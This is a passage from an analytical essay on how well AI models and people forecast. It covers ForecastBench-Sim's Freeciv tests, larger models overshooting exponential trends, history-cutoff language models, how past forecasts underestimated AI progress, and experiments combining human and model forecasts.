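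The two systems' forecasts differ by about as much as the donation's predicted effect. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude's forecast with no donation is slightly higher than FutureSearch's forecast with a donation of $2.47 million. Each system also found things the other missed. Claude used ControlAI's own count of its supporters, while FutureSearch's forecaster applied the question's rules and reduced the count to between 120 and 130. Only Claude found that the GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law.

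FutureSearch is confident in these forecasts because of its forecaster's record on thousands of other questions, and because its impression from reading the reasoning is that decision forecasts work about as well as a great human adviser. It reports no test of whether the estimated effects are correct. Outcomes at the end of 2028 won't show this either, because each project will have received only one of the three funding levels, and nobody will see what would have happened at the other two. A funder with many applicants of similar quality could test the method by choosing some at random to fund, then comparing the average difference in outcomes between funded and unfunded applicants with the average difference the method forecast.

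### ForecastBench-Sim

In a computer game, researchers can observe the alternative history. Lee and colleagues ran 11 games of Freeciv between computer players and stopped each at turn 60. Forecasters get a report of about 300 lines on the state of the game, with tables, a list of events and maps. In one game, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities, and the questions include how many it will have at turn 240 and whether it will have more than 25. The forecasts are for 30 to 210 turns ahead.

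For numeric questions, a model gives five points of a probability distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Lee and colleagues score these with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most *z*, and *y* is the true answer. The second term is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. For any threshold *z*, the squared term is a Brier score. CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds, so lower is better. The results below are for nine models released in 2025, with numeric scores divided by a fixed range for each type of question.

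| Test | Measure | Range across nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no questions | Brier score | 0.220 (GPT-5.1) to 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Numeric questions | Scaled CRPS | 0.283 (o3) to 0.590 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| A civilisation becomes a republic | Improvement from learning of the change | 0.029 to 0.057 |
| A civilisation gains 500 gold | Improvement from learning of the change | 0.013 to 0.062 |

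On yes-or-no questions, the models on average beat the coin-flip score of 0.25 when forecasting 30 turns ahead (0.205) but not 210 turns ahead (0.264). They had little trouble reading the reports, since they answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly. They were also poor at anticipating collapses. Outcomes should fall below a forecaster's 10th percentile one time in ten, but when the models forecast treasuries about 180 to 210 turns ahead, the actual values fell below it about half the time.

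The last two rows of the table show the causal test, which uses the altered copies of saved games. The researchers checked whether telling the model about the change moved its forecast closer to the result in the changed game. All nine models improved on both tests. The result is encouraging, but the tests are not demanding, because a forecast can move in the right direction and still get the size of the effect badly wrong. Some questions ask about the treasury, so part of the improvement with the extra gold may come from simple addition.

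A control experiment with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, makes the result harder to interpret. Adding an empty condition to the question barely changed its Brier score, from 0.169 to 0.165, but telling it about the switch to a republic raised the score to 0.360, much worse than a coin flip. Lee and colleagues treat this as evidence that models respond to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But they don't explain why Opus 4.5 got so much worse when the other nine models improved. They describe the causal tests as demonstrations.

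Ten people also answered 24 of the numeric questions. Their combined forecast scored 0.154, about the same as spreading the probability evenly over the options (0.152), so it is not yet a useful human baseline.

### When more capable models forecast worse

More capable models usually forecast better on ordinary yes-or-no questions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (*Is Capability a Liability?*, 2026) report that the pattern reverses for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. They tested up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always had a better CRPS, and −1 that it always had a worse one.

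| Series | Forecast distance | Correlation (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeciv, six quantities | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, six quantities | 210 turns | −0.42 (−0.72 to −0.02) |
| 50 simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 (−0.83 to −0.26) |
| Steady linear growth, then a crash | Up to 210 steps | +0.61 (+0.30 to +0.82) |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | Up to 210 days | −0.54 (−0.78 to −0.19) |
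| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006 | 36 months | −0.67 (−0.82 to −0.40) |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 (−0.82 to −0.25) |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 (+0.33 to +0.85) |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.03) |

In the simulated epidemics, the models saw 60 days of unlabeled, rising case numbers, and a public-health measure later reduced transmission. The linear series also crashed, but the more capable models kept their advantage on them, so a crash alone isn't enough to produce the reversal.

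Merrill and colleagues trace the problem to the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models detect exponential growth and raise their 90th percentile to match it, but hardly move their 10th percentile. When growth stops, the upper part of the forecast can be too high by an enormous factor.

A yes-or-no score misses most of this error. Suppose two forecasters each put a 70% chance on 200 cases, but the first puts the other 30% on 2,000 cases and the second puts it on 2 million. If the true number is 200, both get a Brier score of 0.09 on whether cases will exceed 1,000, but their CRPS values are 162 and about 180,000. When the researchers turned the models' Freeciv distributions into yes-or-no forecasts, the correlation with capability changed from −0.51 to +0.50. ForecastBench, which scores only probabilities of events, would not detect the problem. Metaculus's numeric questions could,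 but most resolve within weeks or months.

In the 16-week measles forecasts, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have, so most forecasts were too low. The more capable models were closer to right about the upper end, despite scoring worse overall. Merrill and colleagues attribute those worse scores to routine seasons in which the high forecasts didn't come true. A few huge overestimates seem at least as important, since several models had an average error above 100,000 cases while the best had about 400. Capping the forecasts to exclude absurd values might remove much of the effect, but the study didn't try this.

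The researchers also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Assistant training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but never in the linear series. The larger model also made larger errors than the smaller one, even without assistant training.

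They tried several remedies:

- A warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" helped somewhat with house prices, but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.
- Naming the subject moved the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39 and also helped with house prices. These prompts gave the country and start date, or the city, so the models may have remembered what happened next.
- Saying only that the numbers described a communicable disease gave away no outcomes. It moved the 20-week measles correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.
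- Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions.
- Extended reasoning made little difference to three leading models' long-range measles forecasts.

In one hyperinflation forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise Brazil's prices, but it still extrapolated the trend. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high. As in FutureSearch's case of the Nigerian strike, the model mentioned the crucial consideration but did not use it.

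### How far the game and synthetic results carry over

The reversal appears in real data as well as in a game, which strengthens the evidence for it. The measles study is the most convincing because it includes every usable season before the vaccine, whereas for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, the researchers chose periods in which they knew the trend had broken. If growth had continued in those periods, a high upper range would have helped. However, the measles result depends partly on which models are in the sample, since leaving out the three from Mistral weakens the 16-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20.

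Spending on AI and the computing power used in training could grow rapidly and then suddenly stop growing, as these series did. A strategist asking about them should request a full distribution and inspect its upper end. But models in the tests received only a list of numbers or a fixed report and couldn't search, so the results don't show how well a forecasting bot would do with news about chip supplies and budgets. Leaning towards the status quo is also risky, because forecasters have so far tended to underestimate AI progress.

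It is less clear whether the causal results from Freeciv apply to the real world. Models that do well on its yes-or-no questions also tend to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, with a correlation of 0.43, but no similar comparison exists for causal questions. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in games and in the world, even if the world is harder to forecast. That argument is a reasonable basis for preliminary research, but the game's computer players follow fixed rules, while a government may change its plans when it learns about a rival's.

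The Freeciv test also doesn't check for the mistake in the pause example, because the experimenters impose the change of government and the forecaster doesn't have to ask what caused it. To check for it, they would need to compare these forecasts with forecasts about games in which a civilisation changed its government on its own, perhaps because it was losing a war. Lee and colleagues describe such a comparison but haven't released the data for it. They also propose running each game many times from the same starting point, which would separate the effect of a change from luck.

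### Forecasting decades ahead

There is little evidence on how well even people make long-range forecasts. Alexander calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot", but notes that it would not be evidence about AI even if its results hold generally. Shorter-range forecasts suggest that accuracy depends on the subject. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in a 2021 scenario for 2026 held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not.

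Capable language models haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts of events decades ahead. Asking a current model to forecast the twentieth century doesn't help, because its training data covers what happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests avoiding this problem by using events that models recall poorly. This would be difficult over several decades, because a model that can't recall a particular election can still recall larger events, such as the outcome of the Second World War.

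Alexander's preferred experiment is to remove all modern knowledge from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. The closest existing systems are models trained from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish, lists several. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, built so that forecasting tests can't benefit from hindsight. Researchers could ask the 1999 version about the next 25 years and grade its answers immediately.

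Other models have earlier training cutoffs. Talkie, described in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text published before 1931. It predicted steamships and railways for 2026 and doubted that there would be a second world war, though it warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Its developers also gave it nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising the wording was to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more surprising, with a peak for events in the 1950s and 1960s. This is a useful check on what the model knows, but it doesn't measure forecasting skill, because the vocabulary alone would make a description of a satellite launch surprising. A forecasting test would need questions written in the language of the period, and the model would have to give a probability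 for each possible answer.

Later knowledge is also hard to keep out. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and talkie learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations despite a filter. Its developers then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during training, which could have introduced modern assumptions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were more careful at this stage with TypewriterLM, the model of about 7 billion parameters described in *A Language Model from 1913*. They restricted the answers used in its later training to vocabulary from historical documents, and built a set of 2,344 events to test both the model's knowledge and whether that knowledge extends past its cutoff.

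These models are also much weaker than current ones, partly because so little old text survives in usable form. If talkie forecasts 1960 badly, the cause could be the difficulty of the task or the weakness of the model. Researchers could learn more by training models of several sizes on the same text and checking whether the larger ones forecast better at each time horizon. The test questions would still all come from a single course of history, and a model that failed to predict the Second World War would get hundreds of related questions wrong for the same reason.

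## How well people and models have forecast AI itself

A bot that forecasts elections and oil prices well may still do badly on AI progress, which strategists often ask about. People have a longer record of forecasting AI progress than bots do, and it is relevant to bots because both use similar methods. Metaculus found that 40% of the 15 best bot makers in autumn 2025 explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the lower half of the prize winners. About a third of the winners looked up similar questions that had already resolved. Metaculus's own bots use a prompt that favours the status quo.

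### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that came true.

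| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, so caution about new technology alone doesn't explain their AI forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.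 Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Experts don't have an advantage in every AI forecasting contest. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters to predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he ran a follow-up contest for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters guessed too low both times and experts guessed even lower.

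Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of a group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which such rules tend to predict well. It also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks up to 2100. A funder therefore can't use these results to choose between an adviser who fears AI catastrophe and one who doesn't.

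### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
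| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
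| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2022, although they looked only a year ahead. Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Some of the accuracy may have come from late information. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and AI Digest updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after opening it.

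The respondents' largest proportional error was on public concern, which they overestimated about threefold, but Epoch AI was more struck by revenue, which was almost double the median forecast. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third in the survey, forecast revenue of $17 billion. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue. The usual belief is that people make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical use.

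Part of this error came from the survey, whose starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. With that figure and the same growth multiple, Cotra would have forecast about $23 billion, cutting her error almost in half. The rest came from underestimating growth. Epoch AI notes that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. A strategist can guard against outdated starting figures fairly easily by checking the date of each one a bot uses.

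The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. According to Epoch AI, many had argued correctly that models would struggle to invent new threats, but had overlooked how much models could help people with only basic training.

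Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about what the scores mean. A forecaster may expect rapid gains on RE-Bench and still doubt that they bring automated AI research much closer, because real research involves messier problems and far larger codebases. Accurate benchmark forecasts, from people or bots, therefore don't resolve this key disagreement.

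### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about "time horizon", a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that it completes at a given success rate.

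The longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

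The experts' low forecasts are about what a careful forecaster would get by extrapolating the long-run trend instead of the recent one. METR's horizons at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the 80% horizon doubled at that pace from the survey's opening, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If it doubled every three and a half months, roughly the pace of the 50% horizon during 2025, it would reach about 8 hours.

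The same panel gave another low forecast in late 2025, this time of the best score on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

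The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is likely, but one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question is also about the best score by any model, so each new model adds another chance of a lucky result.

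In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress seemed to be speeding up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra says in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that 24 hours already seems far too low, and she guesses more than 100.

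METR may not be able to settle which guess was better. Its tests included only 19 tasks of more than eight hours, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By February, models had become too good for the tests to measure accurately, which made the guesses harder to grade than they had seemed in January.

A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was also surprised twice in a row by how good new models were. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two models from late 2025 as significantly better than expected, and Opus 4.6 as better than expected even after that. The second surprise is more informative than the first because the writer had already had a chance to adjust.

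### Bots on AI questions

Nobody has published an adequate sample of bots' forecasts about AI. Artificial intelligence was one of 17 categories in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, but Metaculus compares the bots with the Pros by question type, not by subject. A breakdown by subject would show little anyway, because only about six of the 99 questions that both groups answered would concern AI if the questions were spread evenly over the categories. With scores varying as much as they did that spring, an average over six questions would be uncertain by about 19 points in either direction, nearly as large as the bots' deficit against the Pros in mid-2025.

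Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists one AI question among the bots' biggest wins. The question, from early 2025, was whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of that quarter's Cup. The Pros gave this a 0.7% chance and the bots gave it 81%. A bot did finish in the top 100.

The two Metaculus bots ranked 277th and 299th at the time. The Pros knew this and expected them to stay there. The bots answering the question were right partly because they failed to find those ranks and relied on a general belief that AI was improving. Under Metaculus's head-to-head rule, the question is worth about 475 points to the bots that answered it, enough to decide the result of any small sample that included it.

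The evidence on 2026 milestones is mostly anecdotal. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. For example, he says that in early summer they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem during 2026. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

In September, OpenAI, which built the model, claimed a proof concerning one of them, the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Mathematicians outside the company have to check the proof. The answer to the forecasting question also depends on whether it asked for an announcement, an accepted proof or a prize.

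Even if the proof holds, the 5% forecast was in line with expert opinion. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Events with a 5% chance should also happen one time in twenty, so this one alone would be little evidence of the forecasters' accuracy.

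Testing models on old questions can't easily fill the gap, because the answers can leak. Even a model that didn't remember what AI could do in 2025 might infer it from its own abilities. A better approach would be to give bots the questions that the expert panel answers each month, record their forecasts on the same day, and publish both sets of forecasts when the questions resolve. This would cost at most a few dollars a question.

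### Why forecasts run low

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened, then adjust slightly for current circumstances. Alexander suggests that this method may fail for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea may work better. The idea he proposes is scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

The usual method could go wrong when growth is exponential. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and has grown from 1 to 8 over the past year. A forecaster who expects it to grow by another 7 over the next year would predict 15, but it would reach 64.

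Assuming that growth continues at the same rate would fix that error. In the 2022 tournament, the rule that continued the current trend did at least as well as the participants. But the revenue forecasts and the panel's time-horizon forecasts already allowed for growth, and were low or look low because growth sped up. Forecasting even faster growth is also risky, since more capable models overshot badly in tests where fast growth suddenly stopped. A forecaster has to judge when growth will speed up or slow down, and no test has shown that bots can do this for AI.

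Some experts told Alexander that there may be no special problem to explain. Most measures of AI ability rise together, so forecasters who missed ten of them may have made only the single mistake of underestimating the general pace between 2022 and 2026. If so, the ten misses are much weaker evidence than ten independent errors would be.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones a 10% chance each, and all ten happen. Either the forecaster is well calibrated and was unlucky, or the forecasts were too low and the true chance of each was 50%. The table shows how likely it is for all ten milestones to happen in each case.

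| How the milestones are related | If the true chance was 10% | If the true chance was 50% | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion | 0.5¹⁰ = 1 in 1,024 | 9.8 million |
| All happen or none do | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

Someone who initially sees a 10% chance that the forecasts were too low should be practically certain of it after ten independent misses, but should raise their estimate to only about 36% if the ten misses had a single cause.

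Real milestones fall between these extremes. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* describes AI progress as a topic with highly correlated questions, and proposes giving related questions less weight. It gives each of *N* logically related questions a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Ten related questions then count as about three independent ones, which would make the ratio in the example roughly 160. Metaculus acknowledges that the right weights are partly a matter of judgement.

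The same reasoning applies to the four AI results in the 2022 tournament. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. However closely the four are linked, that chance can't be higher than the 2.3% the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result. So correlation greatly weakens the evidence against them, but it is still surprising, given their forecasts, that all four happened.

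A single shared mistake is a weaker explanation for why people kept guessing low after seeing earlier misses. If the errors of 2022 were just bad luck, forecasters who updated in 2025 should have been too high about as often as too low. The record since then is mixed. AI Digest's respondents came fairly close on benchmarks, while the expert panel's forecasts on programming and task length look low.

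The misses people write about are also a biased sample, because a forecast that turns out about right rarely gets an article. Alexander links to a long list of failures, but such a list can't show how often forecasters succeeded. AI Digest's survey is better evidence here because it fixed its questions in advance, and the errors on its benchmark questions were much milder. Forecasts based on long-run averages are probably still too low for AI capabilities, but I would not apply a fixed correction to them.

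### The treaty forecast

Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that his movement, which works to reduce the risks of AI, had recently gone "all in" on achieving such a treaty.

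He set the answers aside because the question seemed to him too different from those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. He added that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He was uneasy about this, because he worries in the same article that other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, and he had rejected AI forecasters' answers the first time they seriously challenged his view.

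His first reason is good. No tournament has tested bots on new kinds of treaty, and the agreement between the two systems adds little evidence, since they may rely on similar models and the same news. His second reason is weaker. Experts did better than superforecasters on the 2022 AI questions but worse in Steinhardt's contests. Those results also concern what AI can do, which only partly determines whether governments will sign a treaty.

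An invented example shows how much the bias about AI progress could matter here. Suppose a bot gives a 20% chance that AI will advance fast enough to alarm both governments. It gives a treaty a 4% chance if that happens and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't, which makes the overall chance 1.2%. If the bot is badly wrong about AI and the chance of alarm is really 80%, the overall chance rises to only 3.3%. For it to reach 20%, alarmed governments would have to sign about a quarter of the time. Whether they would is a question about diplomacy, and a record of underestimating benchmark scores is no reason to dismiss the bots' forecasts on it.

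Breaking the question up like this would help Alexander more than accepting or rejecting the 1%. He could ask the systems to estimate each part, replace their estimate of AI progress with his own, and see whether he still disagreed with them. He would then depend on their conditional forecasts, which are less well tested than their ordinary ones.

Asking a model to assume fast AI progress doesn't seem to work. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that he asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute what would happen if someone told a forecasting model to adopt the views of groups that expect AI to advance very quickly. They said the model gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies. He gives no figures and doesn't name the models, so newer ones may do better.

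A strategist can check for this by including questions about outcomes that the assumption should make less likely. For example, assuming very fast AI progress should raise the probability that AI automates AI research by 2028 and lower the probability that a treaty requiring five years of negotiation comes into force before then. If the model raises both, its forecasts under that assumption are no use for choosing a policy.

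A funder deciding whether to support the campaign needs to know how much the money would change the treaty's chances and how much good the treaty would do. A forecast of 1%, even if correct, would therefore not show that the campaign is a mistake. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% could be worth a great deal if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. A treaty with a 50% chance might not need the funder's help.

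## Experiments with people and models working together

Alexander had two answers to weigh on the treaty question, his own and the machines'. Anyone who consults a forecasting bot can likewise follow it, ignore it, or combine its forecast with their own judgement. Combining is worthwhile only if the result is better than the bot's forecast alone, or if it saves time without making the answer worse. Beating an unassisted person is an easier standard, and experiments that use it can make assistance look better than it is.

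### An early experiment with assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested chat assistants on 991 people recruited online. In November 2023 they forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. Each person got one of three assistants at random. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, without internet access. One of these was prompted to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group's assistant was an older, weaker model prompted not to forecast.

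| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 (24% lower) | 0.40 (41% lower) |
| Deliberately biased instructions | 0.64 (28% lower) | 0.47 (29% lower) |

The biased assistant helped about as much as the good one, although its own forecasts were much worse. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant. A question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", the computing speed of its network, partly explains the result. Many participants gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, and the biased assistant's users gave much higher ones. Without that question, the good assistant helped more, but the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the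 data.

Even then, deliberately bad advice reduced the error by 29%. The scoring method may explain this. Schoenegger and colleagues divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors, which was probably very wide. On a question about commercial flights, the biased assistant's own forecast was 46% too high, yet its users' average error was only 3% of that spread. People who have no idea how many planes are in the air gain a lot from a number of roughly the right size, but a strategist who already knows the subject would gain less.

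The biased assistant made individuals more accurate, but it made their median forecast much less accurate when the Bitcoin question was left out. The error of the median was then 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. Wild guesses in opposite directions tend to cancel out in a median, but a bias that everyone gets from the same assistant does not. With all six questions included, the biased assistant's group had the most accurate median, so this evidence is shaky. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another study in which AI advice helped individuals and harmed the crowd. Agreement among colleagues who consulted the same model is weaker evidence than it looks.

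The experiment can't show whether people with a model beat people without one, since every group had some kind of model. It also doesn't include scores for the assistants alone on the scale used for their users.

### New ventures and the "augmentation trap"

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well people, models and combinations of the two could predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. The campaigns were still open, so neither the people nor the models could already know the results. All of them worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

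Each of 19 models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of the 30 projects in both orders. Each model's ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons and produced one joint ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects alone, on camera and without software. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 is what chance would produce.

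| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| The three investors | 0.45, 0.36 and 0.04 |
| The managers' joint ranking | 0.19 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini combined | 0.77 |

The best model's ranking became less accurate when it was combined with the best investor's. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap," where a person who reviews a model's answers at the end can make them worse if the model is already much better than people at the task.

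The evidence for the trap is weaker than the name suggests. The researchers merged finished rankings, so no investor worked with a model, and they acknowledge that people might gain more from working with one while forecasting. With only 30 projects, even the gap between the best model and the best investor isn't quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.063), so the smaller drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could well be due to chance.

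It was also clear only afterwards which model was best. The 19 models scored between 0.25 and 0.74, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 at 0.34 and 0.35, below the best investor. The models' ranking on a second set of 26 projects was only moderately similar. A researcher who had chosen Claude in advance might have benefited from the investor's help.

How well the managers did depends heavily on the measure. Their overall ranking was hardly better than chance, but their top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The second measure matters more to a funder who will back only five projects.

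This task resembles a funder's first sift through grant applications, with many options in a standard format and little time for each, and a model could reasonably help there. But thousands of backers decide the outcome of a Kickstarter campaign within weeks, while the success of a treaty campaign depends on how a few governments react over years. In the experiment, someone had also already found and summarised the relevant information. Most importantly, the experiment tested predictions of which projects would attract money. A safety programme can attract money without reducing any risk, so counting donations can't show whether a funder has judged its effect on risk correctly.

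### When a weaker forecaster still helps

A second opinion improves a forecast only if it corrects the first one's mistakes. Suppose two events both happen, and a strategist can combine forecaster A's predictions with either B's or C's.

| Forecast | First event | Second event | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 40% | 0.185 |
| B, as accurate as A but wrong elsewhere | 40% | 90% | 0.185 |
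| Average of A and B | 65% | 65% | 0.123 |
| C, much less accurate | 30% | 60% | 0.325 |
| Average of A and C | 60% | 50% | 0.205 |
| A, moved 15% of the way towards C | 81% | 43% | 0.181 |

Averaging A with B improves accuracy a lot because their large errors fall on different events. Averaging A with C reduces accuracy, but moving A slightly towards C improves it a little because C contains information about the second event that A lacks.

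Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule. If *g* is the existing forecast, *f* the new one and *y* the outcome, the combined forecast is *g* + λ(*f* − *g*), and the best weight is

λ = mean of (*y* − *g*)(*f* − *g*) ÷ mean of (*f* − *g*)².

The weight is positive when the new forecaster tends to disagree in the direction of the truth. For A and C, the weight is 0.03 ÷ 0.20 = 0.15. In a plain average, it is always 0.5.

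The same reasoning suggests that Csaszar's investor had little to add to Gemini's ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.50. Equal weights were a mistake, but I estimate from the published correlations that even ideal weights would have raised the result only from 0.74, for Gemini alone, to about 0.75.

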